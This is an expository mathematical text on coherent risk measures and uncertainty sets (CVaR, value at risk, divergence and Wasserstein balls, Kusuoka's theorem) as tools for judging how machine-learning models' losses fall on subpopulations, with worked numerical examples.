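Without a reference distribution, the Fatou property no longer suffices. Delbaen's example is a risk measure for losses defined on the interval from 0 to 1. It takes the highest loss after ignoring topologically negligible sets (countable unions of nowhere dense sets). The measure is coherent and has a pointwise version of the Fatou property, but any distribution in its set would have to give every negligible set probability zero, and no ordinary probability distribution on the interval does.

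In the general case, the largest expectation may also be a limit that no single distribution attains. Suppose the loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P, and the set contains every distribution dominated by P. The measure is then 1. Some distributions in the set have an expected loss of 0.999, but none reaches 1, because a loss of exactly 1 has probability zero under P. For CVaR, the cap on the density ratio ensures that some distribution always attains the maximum.

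Li and colleagues state the theorem for losses with a finite k-th moment. Their version is slightly too strong because it adds that the measure is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of losses and not on who bears them. An arbitrary set of distributions doesn't guarantee this. For example, if two outcomes are equally likely and the set contains only the distribution that gives them weights 0.9 and 0.1, a loss of 1 on only the first outcome has risk 0.9 and a loss of 1 on only the second has risk 0.1, although both losses have the same distribution.

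### Different sets with the same measure

Suppose one evaluator considers five distributions, each with all its weight on one of the groups A to E, and another considers every distribution over the five groups. Both get a worst-case expected loss of 0.60, the largest group loss in the running example. The expected loss under a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected losses, so adding mixtures to a set never raises the supremum of the expected losses. Adding limits doesn't either. If the set contains distributions that give group E weights of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, their expected losses already get arbitrarily close to the expected loss with all the weight on E.

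The closed convex hull of a set of scenarios contains the scenarios, all their mixtures, and the limits of those mixtures. Two sets with the same hull give the same measure, so evaluators who list different scenarios may still agree on the risk of every model. Under Delbaen's conditions the converse also holds, so each measure corresponds to exactly one closed convex set.

Delbaen defines CVaR by starting with the distributions obtained by restricting P to an event of probability greater than α. Each one corresponds to choosing a definite set of people and averaging over them. This collection isn't convex. If P is nonatomic, meaning that every event of positive probability can be split into smaller ones of positive probability, the collection's closed convex hull consists of all distributions with a density ratio of at most 1/α, and the resulting risk measure is CVaR. If the groups can't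 be split, the hull is smaller. At α = 0.3, an evaluator who may combine only whole groups has to take at least two of them. The worst pair is D and E, with an average loss of 0.375, whereas CVaR is 0.45.

Ang and colleagues show that the maximum of two finite coherent measures is also coherent, and that its set is the convex hull of the union of their two sets. The minimum is generally not coherent. For example, with two outcomes, let one measure be the loss on the first outcome and the other the loss on the second. Their minimum is 0 for the loss vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 for the average of those two vectors, which violates convexity.

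### Why value at risk is not coherent

Value at risk, long the standard measure in banking, is a quantile of the loss (the 95% quantile at α = 0.05). The table compares it with CVaR for loans that each have a 4% chance of losing everything lent. In the second row, the two loans fail independently.

| Lending | Chance of no loss | 95% quantile | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to one borrower | 96% | 0 | 80 |
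| 100 to each of two borrowers | 92.16% | 100 | 103.2 |
| 200 to one borrower | 96% | 0 | 160 |

One loan of 100 is safe 96% of the time, so its 95% quantile is 0. Both loans are safe only 0.96² = 92.16% of the time, so the quantile for the pair is 100, more than the sum of the individual quantiles. CVaR for one loan is (0.04 × 100)/0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 0.16% in which both fail and another 4.84% in which one fails, so CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2. This is well below 160, the sum of the individual CVaRs.

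In the general pattern given by Föllmer and Weber, two events each have probability at most α, but the probability that at least one of them happens is more than α. The events don't have to be independent.

The theorem shows why value at risk can't be written as a worst-case expectation over any set of distributions. If the worst-case expectation is 0 for each loan, then every distribution in the set gives each loan an expected loss of at most 0. The pair's expected loss is the sum of the two, so it is also at most 0 under every distribution, and the worst case can't be 100. Delbaen gives another proof that value at risk is not coherent. He shows that on a nonatomic space no coherent measure is finite for every random loss. Value at risk is a quantile, so it is always finite. It also satisfies monotonicity, translation equivariance and positive homogeneity, so it must fail convexity.

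The last row of the table shows the practical harm. A lender who must keep the 95% quantile at zero may lend 200 to one borrower but may not split it between two. Föllmer and Schied report the criticism that value at risk encourages banks to accumulate losses in particular scenarios, and this is a small example.

The equivalent in prediction is a model that concentrates its errors on a few people. Suppose two separate groups each make up 4% of the population. One model has a loss of 1 on everyone in the first group and 0 on everyone else, and another does the same for the second group. Both have a 95% quantile of 0, so an evaluator who looks only at that quantile sees no problem with either. If a coin toss decides which model handles each case, everyone in the two groups has an expected loss of 0.5. Together the groups make up 8% of the population, so the 95% quantile of expected loss rises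 to 0.5, even though the losses are spread more evenly. CVaR at α = 0.05, by contrast, falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Quantiles don't always fail in this way. Föllmer and Weber note that value at risk is convex among jointly normal losses when α is at most 0.5. But the losses that matter most for a badly served minority are far from normal, because they are zero for most people and large for a few.

Value at risk isn't coherent, and Delbaen proves that in general there is no smallest coherent measure that never falls below it. But if P is nonatomic and we consider only law-invariant measures with the Fatou property, there is a smallest one, which is CVaR. To see why, take the worst part of the population, slightly more than a share α, and replace each loss there by the average over that part. The quantile of the new losses is this tail average, so their risk must be at least as large. The new losses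 are also a limit of averages of copies of the original losses in which people in the tail have swapped losses. Each copy has the same distribution as the original and therefore the same risk, so by convexity and the Fatou property the limit has no greater risk. The risk of the original losses is therefore at least the tail average.

### Coherent measures that nobody should use

The theorem guarantees that a set of distributions exists, but not that the set is sensible. If 𝒬 contains only the distribution that puts all its weight on group A, the measure is group A's loss, which satisfies all four axioms. In the running example it equals 0.05, a quarter of the population's average loss, and it would stay at 0.05 even if the model failed everyone else. At the other extreme, if 𝒬 contains every distribution dominated by P, the measure is the largest possible loss and has the drawbacks of pure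 worst-case analysis.

Delbaen's relevance condition rules out some of the least cautious measures. A measure is "relevant" if a loss on any event of positive probability, with no loss elsewhere, has positive risk. For measures with the Fatou property, this holds exactly when some distribution in the closed convex set that represents the measure gives positive probability to every event that P does. The measure that averages loss over group A alone is not relevant, because it assigns zero risk to a loss that falls only on people outside the group.

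The other check is whether the measure exceeds the mean. If P belongs to the set, the measure can't be below the mean, but it may equal the mean even when losses are very unequal. Ang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes that are equally likely under P. A second distribution gives them weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and the set contains both distributions and all their mixtures. For losses of 0, 1 and 2, every distribution in the set has an expected loss of 1, so the measure equals the mean. They prove that, with finitely many outcomes, a coherent measure exceeds the mean for every unequal list of losses if and only if the set contains all distributions sufficiently close to P.

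A set can pass both checks and still be hard to justify. Li and colleagues complain that researchers often choose uncertainty sets for mathematical convenience and that the resulting population shifts are difficult to interpret. Ang and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that such sets are arbitrary, and suggest that the link to coherent risk measures may supply a foundation. The link lets a developer who can't say why a set contains the right distributions defend the corresponding risk measure instead. But this foundation is only partial, because the loss of group A and CVaR both satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which to use.

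An evaluator can at least inspect the distribution that attains the maximum for the model under review. For the running example at α = 0.3, that distribution is two thirds group E and one third group D. Someone who knows the setting can say whether a clinic or a region with roughly that mix exists, or might exist in a few years. The answer applies only to that model, because another model may have a different worst distribution. The model with the five losses in reverse order has the same CVaR of 0.45, but its worst distribution is two thirds group A and one third group B.

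## Which sets of distributions give which risk measures

Researchers seldom list the distributions in an uncertainty set one by one. Most take a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the reference distribution P. The distance is often a φ-divergence,

D(Q, P) = E[φ(w)],

where w is the density ratio of Q to P, the expectation is under P, and φ is a convex function that is zero at w = 1 and never negative. The choice of φ determines how far Q moves from P when it gives some cases more weight and others less.

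Restricting P to a group with share m multiplies the weight of its members by 1/m and everyone else's by 0, so the restricted distribution lies at distance mφ(1/m) + (1 − m)φ(0) from P. Every other subpopulation with a share of at least m has density ratios between 0 and 1/m, and because φ is convex, its distance is no larger. Any of these balls with this radius therefore contains every subpopulation that makes up at least m of the population, and its worst-case expected loss is at least CVaR at α = m.

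| Divergence | φ(w) | Distance of a group with share m |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (Pearson) | (w − 1)² | 1/m − 1 |
| Relative entropy | w log w − w + 1 | log(1/m) |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of w − 1 | 1 − m |
| Chi-square (Neyman) | (w − 1)²/w | infinite unless m = 1 |

CVaR fits the same pattern, with a φ that is 0 for w up to 1/α and infinite above it.

Neyman's version of chi-square has an infinite φ(0), so a group that leaves anyone out is infinitely far from P, even if it contains 99% of the population. The names can be confusing, because Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, call Neyman's version "χ²-distance" and Pearson's "modified chi-squared". Below, "chi-square" means Pearson's version.

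### Chi-square balls

Papers on these balls write ρ for the radius, the same letter that stood for a risk measure above. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under P. For any Q in the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[wL] − μ = E[(w − 1)(L − μ)] ≤ √ρ σ.

The two sides are equal when w = 1 + √ρ (L − μ)/σ. If none of these weights is negative, they define a distribution in the ball, and the worst-case expected loss is the mean plus √ρ standard deviations.

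The running example has μ = 0.20 and σ = 0.2025, so the value at ρ = 0.25 is 0.301. The weights run from 0.63 for group A to 1.99 for group E, so E makes up 40% of the worst distribution instead of 20%. A ball of this size contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 80%. Its value is higher than CVaR at α = 0.8, which is 0.2375, because the ball also contains many distributions that are not such subpopulations.

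Group A's weight falls to zero at ρ = 1.82, and beyond that point the simple formula needs a negative weight. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, derived the exact value for a finite number of outcomes. As ρ grows, the outcomes with the lowest losses drop out one after another. If the remaining ones have total share s, mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, the value is

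μₛ + σₛ √(sρ − (1 − s)).

At ρ = 3, groups B to E remain, with s = 0.8, and the value is 0.549. Groups B and C drop out together at ρ = 3.17. At ρ = 4, only E remains and the value is 0.60. This is the largest loss in the population, so the value stays at 0.60 for every larger ρ. The simple formula gives 0.605 at ρ = 4 and 0.807 at ρ = 9, both above the largest loss.

Negative weights also break monotonicity. At ρ = 4, cutting group A's loss from 0.05 to 0 raises the formula's result from 0.605 to 0.611, while the exact value stays at 0.60.

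The formula is always valid as an upper bound, though. The average loss of any subpopulation with share at least m is at most μ + σ√(1/m − 1), so an evaluator who has only a published mean and standard deviation can still bound that loss. In the running example, the bound for a 5% subpopulation is 1.08, compared with 4 from the mean alone. For a 20% subpopulation it is 0.605, and group E's actual loss is 0.60.

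For losses with any distribution, Duchi and Namkoong give a threshold formula like the one for CVaR. With the radius as defined here (theirs is half as large, because they put a factor of ½ in the divergence), the value is

min over η { η + √(1 + ρ) · √E[((L − η)₊)²] }.

The excess over the threshold is now squared, so a few very large losses matter more than they do in CVaR. The search is still over a single number, which helps explain why the ball is attractive for training. Hashimoto and colleagues use it when group labels are missing.

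Another way to repair the mean-plus-deviation formula is to count only losses above the mean. Ang and colleagues study the measure μ + λ√E[((L − μ)₊)²] and prove it coherent for λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it equals 0.379 in the running example. Their counterexample for λ above 1, shifted so that losses are not negative, has a loss of 0 for a small share p of cases and 1 for the rest. With λ = 2 and p = 0.1, the measure is 1.09, although no loss exceeds 1. The coherent version is limited for fairness because its uncertainty set contains no group on its own, however large. The set contains only distributions for which the root mean square of w − min w is at most λ. Any distribution that leaves someone out has a smallest weight of 0 and a root mean square weight above 1, so it falls outside the set.

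### Higher-order CVaR

Raising the excess to a power k gives the higher-order CVaR,

min over η { η + (1/α) (E[((L − η)₊)^k])^(1/k) },

which is ordinary CVaR at k = 1. For k = 2, Li and colleagues show that the uncertainty set consists of all distributions with E[w²] ≤ 1/α². This is the chi-square ball with ρ = 1/α² − 1.

A group with share m of the population has E[w²] = 1/m, so the set contains it whenever m is at least α². The smallest subpopulation that counts in full therefore has size α² rather than α. With α = 0.5, the set includes groups as small as a quarter of the population, and the running example's value is 0.549, compared with 0.32 for CVaR at the same α. For general k the limit is α^k, so with α = 0.1 and k = 3 the set includes groups as small as a thousandth of the population.

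Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, replace the factor 1/α with (1/α)^(1/k), so that the smallest group in the set has share α for every k. The two versions differ greatly at small α. For second-order CVaR at 5%, the set includes groups down to 5% with their factor and down to 0.25% with 1/α, so an evaluator needs to know which factor a paper used.

Higher powers also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong bound the gap between a trained model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/2) for k up to 2 and like n^(−1/k) for larger k, and they prove that no method can do better in general. At k = 3, reducing the gap tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data.

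### Relative-entropy balls

The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is E[w log w], and a group with share α has relative entropy log(1/α). Amir Ahmadi-Javid used the ball with that radius to define the entropic value at risk, which has the computable form

min over s > 0 { (1/s) (log E[exp(sL)] + log(1/α)) }.

The worst distribution has weights proportional to exp(sL), where s attains the minimum. In the running example at α = 0.5, s is about 4.95 and the value is 0.474.

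Pichler and Schlotter place this measure, the chi-square ball and CVaR in one family. They require the Rényi entropy of order q, log(E[w^q])/(q − 1), to be at most log(1/α). In the limit as q approaches 1, this entropy is relative entropy. Order 2 gives the chi-square ball with ρ = 1/α − 1, and infinite order gives CVaR. A group with share α has Rényi entropy log(1/α) at every order, so it always lies on the boundary of the set. For any other distribution, the entropy never falls as q rises, so a lower order gives a larger set and a more cautious measure.

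| α | CVaR | Chi-square ball, ρ = 1/α − 1 | Entropic value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.402 | 0.474 |
| 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.509 | 0.558 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With relative entropy, the worst case can be infinite if losses have no upper limit. Duchi and Namkoong note that it is finite only if E[exp(sL)] is finite for some positive s. Log-normal losses fail this condition, although all their moments are finite. A test sample would not reveal the problem, because the estimate from any finite sample is finite, though it would keep growing as the evaluator collected more data. Jin and colleagues similarly find that the worst CVaR over a relative-entropy ball is finite for normal losses and infinite for log-normal ones.

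They also criticise CVaR's own set for being too narrow, since its cap on the density ratio excludes every distribution with a heavier tail than P. For example, if losses are exponential with mean 1, no CVaR set contains the exponential distribution with mean 1.5, even though its chi-square distance from P is only ⅓. The objection matters less for evaluation than it may seem, because CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1.69 for these losses, which is already higher than the excluded distribution's mean.

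### Penalties instead of limits

A penalty that rises with a distribution's distance from P can replace the ball's hard limit. Every dominated distribution then counts, at a price. Jin and colleagues give the general formula

max over Q { E_Q[L] − D(Q, P) } = min over η { η + E[φ*(L − η)] },

where φ*(x) is the largest value of xt − φ(t) over all t. For the ball itself, the corresponding formula has a second variable, λ, which acts as the price of distance:

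min over η and λ ≥ 0 { η + λρ + λE[φ*((L − η)/λ)] }.

With a penalty, the analyst fixes the multiplier on divergence from the reference distribution in advance, whereas with a ball the minimisation determines the multiplier, which then changes with the scale of the losses.

This difference determines whether the measure is coherent. If the penalty is relative entropy divided by γ, the result is the entropic risk measure, (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], which is convex but not positively homogeneous (*Monetary Measures of Risk*, 2018). With γ = 1, it gives 0.222 for the running example, barely above the mean. Doubling every loss gives 0.497, more than twice as much. If the evaluator records the original losses in percent and keeps γ = 1, the result is 58.4%, close to group E's 60%. The change of units makes a mild measure almost maximally cautious unless the evaluator also divides γ by 100.

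The entropic value at risk avoids this by choosing γ separately for each loss. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, describes it in terms of utility, as the largest of a family of entropic measures, each adjusted for the level α. In terms of loss, it is the minimum over γ > 0 of the entropic risk plus log(1/α)/γ.

A penalty also gives smaller groups a weaker guarantee. For a group with share m, the entropic risk measure is at least the group's average loss minus log(1/m)/γ. At γ = 10, the lower bound from group E is 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44, and the actual value is 0.442. For a group with the same loss but a share of 1%, the bound would be only 0.14. Someone who thinks that a person's claim shouldn't depend on how many others share their situation will find this hard to defend, though a ball treats groups that fall outside it no better.

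### Total variation and fixed group shares

In a total-variation ball of radius δ, the worst distribution moves a share δ of the population's weight from the lowest losses to the highest loss. With δ = 0.1 in the running example, half of group A's weight moves to group E, and the value rises from 0.20 to 0.255. The only subpopulations in the ball are those that make up at least 90% of the population, but the ball also contains distributions that move the whole 10% to a single record. One mislabelled case with a loss of 1 among 10,000 could therefore add up to 0.1 to the result. If losses are unbounded, the worst case is infinite for any positive δ.

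Ang and colleagues describe another set with unlimited density ratios, in which every group keeps its share but the mix of people inside a group can change in any way. The corresponding risk measure is the average of the groups' largest losses, weighted by the groups' shares. If half of group E had a loss of 1.00 and half 0.20, and everyone within each other group had the same loss, the measure would be 0.28. It suits an evaluator who trusts the census figures for the groups but not the sampling within them. It doesn't address the possibility that a clinic serves mostly group E, because E makes up 20% of every distribution in the set.

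Kuhn and colleagues explain when a φ-divergence ball can contain distributions that P does not dominate, meaning distributions that put weight on cases that never occur under P. If φ(w) grows faster than linearly in w, as it does for chi-square and relative entropy, P dominates every distribution in the ball. For total variation, φ(w) grows only linearly, so the worst distribution in the ball may put weight on such cases. The value then depends on the highest loss the evaluator considers possible, as well as on the losses that occur under P.

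### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how similar cases are. It measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into another, when it is moved as efficiently as possible. A Wasserstein ball around the distribution of an adult hospital's patients can contain distributions that include seventeen-year-olds, because they are close to eighteen-year-olds with similar features. No distribution dominated by the hospital's includes them, since the hospital has no patients of that age.

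A Wasserstein ball includes distributions on cases outside the test set, so the observed losses no longer determine the worst-case value. Suppose one model's loss is |x|, another's is 10|x|, and every test case has the feature value x = 0. Both models then have a loss of 0 on every test case, so every coherent measure of their observed losses is 0. But with a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, their worst-case expected losses are 0.1 and 1. The Wasserstein value still satisfies the four axioms if a "loss" means a function on all possible cases, but it is not law-invariant, and an evaluator can't compute it from a list of test losses. They also need to know, or assume, how the model behaves between and beyond the test points and what the right answers there would be.

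The radius also has no fixed relation to a subpopulation's size. When transport cost is proportional to distance, the Wasserstein distance from P to the distribution of a group with share m is (1 − m) times the distance between that group and everyone else. A 1% group at distance 0.1 from everyone else is therefore 0.099 from P, while a 50% group at distance 10 is 5 from P. A ball of radius 1 around P contains the 1% group's distribution but not the 50% group's.

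In *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use such a ball to test a trained classifier. They measure unfairness as a gap between two groups among people whose true outcome is positive, and use linear programs to bound the highest and lowest gap over the ball. The more the analyst trusts the records of people's groups and true outcomes, the more a change to those records adds to the distance between distributions. Their ball also keeps the share of each combination of group and outcome fixed, so the test shows whether the classifier would still be judged fair if people's features changed, but not if the mix of groups changed.

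### Choosing the radius

The distance formula at the start gives a radius large enough to include every subpopulation above a chosen size. Going from a radius back to a size is harder because a ball also contains distributions that give part of the weight to a very small group. Duchi and Namkoong call a precise connection between the two challenging. For a chi-square ball, the largest weight a group with share m can receive is m + √(ρm(1 − m)), capped at 1. The table shows the largest weights under three sets that each contain every subpopulation of at least 20%.

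| Group's share of the population | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Chi-square, ρ = 4 | Relative entropy, radius log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 21% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% | 49% | 73% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under relative entropy, one person in a thousand can make up a third of the worst distribution. Li and colleagues observe that higher-order CVaR takes arbitrarily small subpopulations into account. It does so in the same sense, since a very small group can make up part of the worst distribution but not all of it.

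A given radius therefore doesn't correspond to the same α for every model. At ρ = 0.25, the chi-square value for the running example equals CVaR at α = 0.55. For a model with a loss of 1 on 1% of people and 0 on everyone else, the chi-square value at the same radius is 0.060, which is CVaR at α = 0.17. An evaluator who cares about a minimum group size can avoid this problem by using CVaR. An evaluator who prefers a ball, perhaps because tiny groups should count for something, could report the largest weights as well as the radius.

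Some researchers use a ball for a different purpose, to allow for sampling error, and shrink its radius in proportion to 1/n. With a chi-square radius of 2.71/n, the worst-case average loss over the ball is the sample mean plus 1.645 standard errors, the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit for the average loss. For 10,000 cases, the only subpopulations this ball is guaranteed to contain are those that make up at least 99.97% of the sample. Such a result can be called "distributionally robust" and still offer almost no protection to minorities. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed as n grows, because a difference between populations doesn't shrink when the sample gets larger.

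They regard the choice of divergence and radius for training as an open question and offer two heuristics. A developer can sort the training cases by label into five equal groups, hold back a fifth of each, train with several radii and powers, and keep the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-back group. If a small dataset from a worse-than-average subpopulation exists, the developer can tune on that instead. In simulations, both methods gave good results on the worst subpopulation with a moderate increase in average loss, and tuning on the extra dataset worked even for rare groups quite unlike the one it came from. However, these were regressions with two features, where a model has few ways to perform badly on one group without also performing badly on similar groups.

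## Risk measures built from subpopulations of every size

CVaR gives full weight to subpopulations down to one chosen size. A divergence ball also gives some weight to smaller ones, but its radius alone doesn't show how much. A 2001 theorem by the mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka makes the two comparable. It expresses any coherent risk measure that ignores who bears which loss in terms of CVaRs at different tail masses.

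### Law invariance

A risk measure is law-invariant if it assigns the same value to any two losses with the same distribution ("law" is an older word for a probability distribution). In the running example each group makes up 20% of the population, so a law-invariant measure assigns the same value to the losses 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60 regardless of which group has which loss. For groups of equal size, law invariance therefore amounts to anonymity. CVaR is law-invariant. The loss of group A alone is a coherent risk measure but is not law-invariant. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, note that decision theorists call law invariance "probabilistic sophistication".

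Law invariance and convexity together matter for fairness because they imply that the even model is at least as good as the running example under every law-invariant coherent measure. To show this, we can shift the five losses along by one group at a time until each group has had each loss once. The five arrangements have the same risk by law invariance, and their average is a loss of 0.20 for every group. By convexity, this average has no greater risk than the running example. A constant loss of 0.20 has a risk of exactly 0.20, so the risk of the running example is at least 0.20, its mean loss.

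### Averaging over subpopulation sizes

An evaluator who cares most about the worst-off fifth, but also about everyone else, can give half the weight to CVaR at α = 0.2 and half to the mean, which is CVaR at α = 1. In the running example, the result is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40.

The result is also a worst-case expectation, and *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2018) gives a formula for the density ratios of the worst distribution. A weight c on CVaR at tail mass α adds c/α to the ratio of everyone in the worst share α. Group E belongs to both the worst fifth and the whole population, so its ratio is 0.5/0.2 + 0.5/1 = 3. The other groups have a ratio of 0.5, so group E makes up 60% of the worst distribution and each of the others 10%.

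No ratio falls below 0.5, so every group influences the result. CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.60 for both the running example and the levelled-down model, in which every group has a loss of 0.60. The half-and-half average is 0.40 for the first and 0.60 for the second. This average also falls when group A's loss falls, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 stays the same.

A measure with one fixed weighting of tail masses is a spectral risk measure. For a weighting λ,

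ρ(L) = ∫ CVaR_α(L) dλ(α) = ∫ σ(u) q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the loss, and σ(u), the spectrum, is the density ratio for cases at that quantile. The spectrum averages to 1 and never decreases as u rises, so a case with a higher loss never counts for less.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) writes the spectrum for a sample of n cases as n weights that sum to 1, ordered from smallest to largest. An evaluator sorts the losses the same way, multiplies each loss by the weight in the same position, and adds the products. The uncertainty set consists of all reorderings of the weights and all mixtures of those reorderings. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 on the five groups, the set contains every distribution that gives each group at least 10%.

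Training with a spectral measure is harder, because small random batches give biased estimates of it. In a batch of one case, every spectral measure equals that case's loss, so averaging over many such batches gives the ordinary mean. The algorithm of Mehta and colleagues reduces this bias by keeping a table with a recent loss for every training case and computing the weights from it. In their experiments, it converged up to two or three times as fast as standard methods.

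Spectral measures belong to a larger family that several fields discovered separately. Pesenti, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Optimizing distortion riskmetrics with distributional uncertainty*, mention L-functionals in statistics, Yaari's dual utility in economics and distorted premium principles in insurance. They describe the family through a distortion function h, where h(p) is the total weight that a measure gives to the worst-off share p of the population. In the half-and-half example, h(0.2) = 0.6 and h(0.4) = 0.7. A measure is convex exactly when its h is concave, meaning that each slice of the population, moving from the worst off to the best off, adds no more weight than an equal slice before it. Value at risk is not convex, because its h stays at 0 up to the tail mass α and then jumps to 1. It therefore gives no weight to the worst-off share α and all its weight to people at the edge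 of that share.

### Kusuoka's theorem

By Kusuoka's theorem, every law-invariant coherent risk measure on a nonatomic space has the form

ρ(L) = largest value of ∫ CVaR_α(L) dλ(α) over λ in Λ

for some set Λ of weightings. Kusuoka assumed the Fatou property, the continuity condition that Delbaen's theorem requires. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2006), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures Have the Fatou Property*, showed that he didn't need to, because law invariance already implies it.

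The proof uses sorting, and five groups of equal size are enough to illustrate it. By the general equivalence, the measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. The measure doesn't depend on which group has which loss, so we can also maximise over all arrangements of the losses without changing its value. For any distribution, the arrangement with the highest expected loss puts the largest loss on the group with the largest weight, the second-largest loss on the group with the second-largest weight, and so on. If a larger loss were on a smaller weight, swapping the two losses would raise the expected loss. Therefore, only the sorted list of each distribution's weights matters.

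A list of weights sorted from the best-off group to the worst-off can be written as a sum of parts, each of which puts equal weight on the k worst-off of the five groups for some k. Equal weights on the k worst-off groups give CVaR at α = k/5, so the full list gives a weighted average of CVaRs. Each distribution in the set gives one such average, and the risk measure is the largest of them.

The chi-square ball of radius 0.25, for instance, has a value of 0.301 in the running example. The density ratios of its worst distribution range from 0.63 for group A to 1.99 for group E, and the table splits these ratios into steps.

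| Groups on the step | Tail mass α | Rise in density ratio | Weight (α × rise) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 1 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.20 |
| B to E | 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.2375 |
| D and E | 0.4 | 0.123 | 0.049 | 0.375 |
| E | 0.2 | 1.111 | 0.222 | 0.60 |

The weights sum to 1, and the weighted average of the CVaRs is again 0.301. For this model, the ball gives 63% of the weight to the mean and 22% to the worst-off fifth. Another model can have a different worst distribution and so a different weighting.

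For a continuous population, the proof in Li and colleagues replaces the staircase with an integral. A density ratio w corresponds to the weighting that gives tail masses up to α (for α below 1) a total weight of

E[(w − q_w(1 − α))₊],

where q_w is the quantile function of w. At α = 0.2, this expression gives the 0.222 in the last row of the table. The argument needs a nonatomic space at the sorting step, because matching the largest losses with the largest weights may require dividing the population very finely.

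### When one weighting is enough

Suppose an evaluator reports whichever is larger, CVaR at α = 0.4 or the half-and-half average. For the running example these are 0.375 and 0.40, so the risk is 0.40. Suppose the model also causes a second kind of loss, 0.50 for groups D and E and nothing for the others. For this loss the two numbers are 0.50 and 0.35, so the risk is 0.50. For the total loss they are 0.875 and 0.75, so the risk is 0.875, which is less than 0.90, the sum of the two separate risks.

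A spectral measure would give exactly the sum. The two losses are comonotone, meaning that no group is worse off than another in one loss and better off in the other. One ordering of the groups from best off to worst off therefore works for both losses and their total, so the spectrum gives each group the same weight in all three calculations. Uğurlu (2014), in *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces*, includes the converse in his statement of Kusuoka's theorem: if a law-invariant coherent measure on a nonatomic space is additive for comonotone losses, one weighting is enough to represent it.

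Shapiro (2013), in *On Kusuoka representation of law invariant risk measures*, shows that a single weighting suffices if and only if one density ratio generates the whole uncertainty set, and that this weighting is then unique. Pichler and Shapiro prove that measures needing several weightings also have a unique smallest closed set of them. A longer list may contain weightings that never affect the measure's value. Since CVaR never rises with α, an evaluator can drop any weighting that can be obtained from another on the list by moving weight to larger tail masses. For example, the larger of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.2 is always CVaR at α = 0.2.

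### A choice about which sizes matter

Li and colleagues restate Kusuoka's theorem for evaluators of machine learning models. They apply it to the conditional risk, which is the expected loss among cases that have the same values of chosen attributes. Their "generalized worst-case subpopulation performance" is the largest weighted average of CVaRs over a set Λ of weightings. In Theorem 5, they prove that every such measure is coherent, law-invariant and lower semicontinuous, and that on a nonatomic space every risk measure with these properties has this form. They write that their proof "is not novel" and credit Kusuoka's representation. They add the interpretation that a weighting expresses how much the evaluator cares about subpopulations of each size.

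This interpretation makes risk measures easier for developers and evaluators to discuss. Few people have an opinion on whether a chi-square radius should be 0.25, but many could say whether 22% is a reasonable weight for the worst-off fifth. Because subpopulations overlap, a subpopulation's explicit weight can be smaller than its share of the worst distribution. In the half-and-half example, the worst-off fifth has an explicit weight of 50% but makes up 60% of the worst distribution, since its members also count towards the mean. When Λ contains many weightings, the one that applies depends on the model's losses. The set for higher-order CVaR, for example, includes weightings that put some weight on arbitrarily small subpopulations.

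The theorem also implies that, on a nonatomic space, every law-invariant coherent measure except the mean itself is greater than the mean whenever losses are unequal. This is because CVaR at any α below 1 is greater than the mean for unequal losses, so any weighting that isn't entirely on α = 1 gives a value above the mean.

The same is true with equally likely outcomes. The three-outcome example from Ang and colleagues, where the measure equals the mean for losses of 0, 1 and 2, doesn't contradict this, because that measure isn't law-invariant. Its set contains the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ but not the rearrangement ¼, ¼ and ½, under which the expected loss is 1.25 instead of 1.

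### Which uncertainty sets qualify

A worst-case expectation over an arbitrary set of distributions need not be law-invariant, as the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 showed. However, Lemma 3 in Li and colleagues, as printed, implies that it always is.

The error doesn't affect the proof of Theorem 5, which assumes law invariance. But it undermines the same paper's broader claim that generalized subpopulation performance can represent any worst-case performance over distribution shifts. This representation is possible only when the worst-case measure is law-invariant.

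Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, gives the missing condition, which is that a set containing a density ratio w must also contain every density ratio with the same distribution as w. For example, if the set allows one particular tenth of the population to triple in weight while everyone else's weight shrinks in proportion, it must allow the same for every other tenth. On a nonatomic space, any set that satisfies this condition gives a law-invariant measure, and any closed convex set that gives a law-invariant measure satisfies the condition. Shen and colleagues cite the same equivalence from a textbook by Föllmer and Schied.

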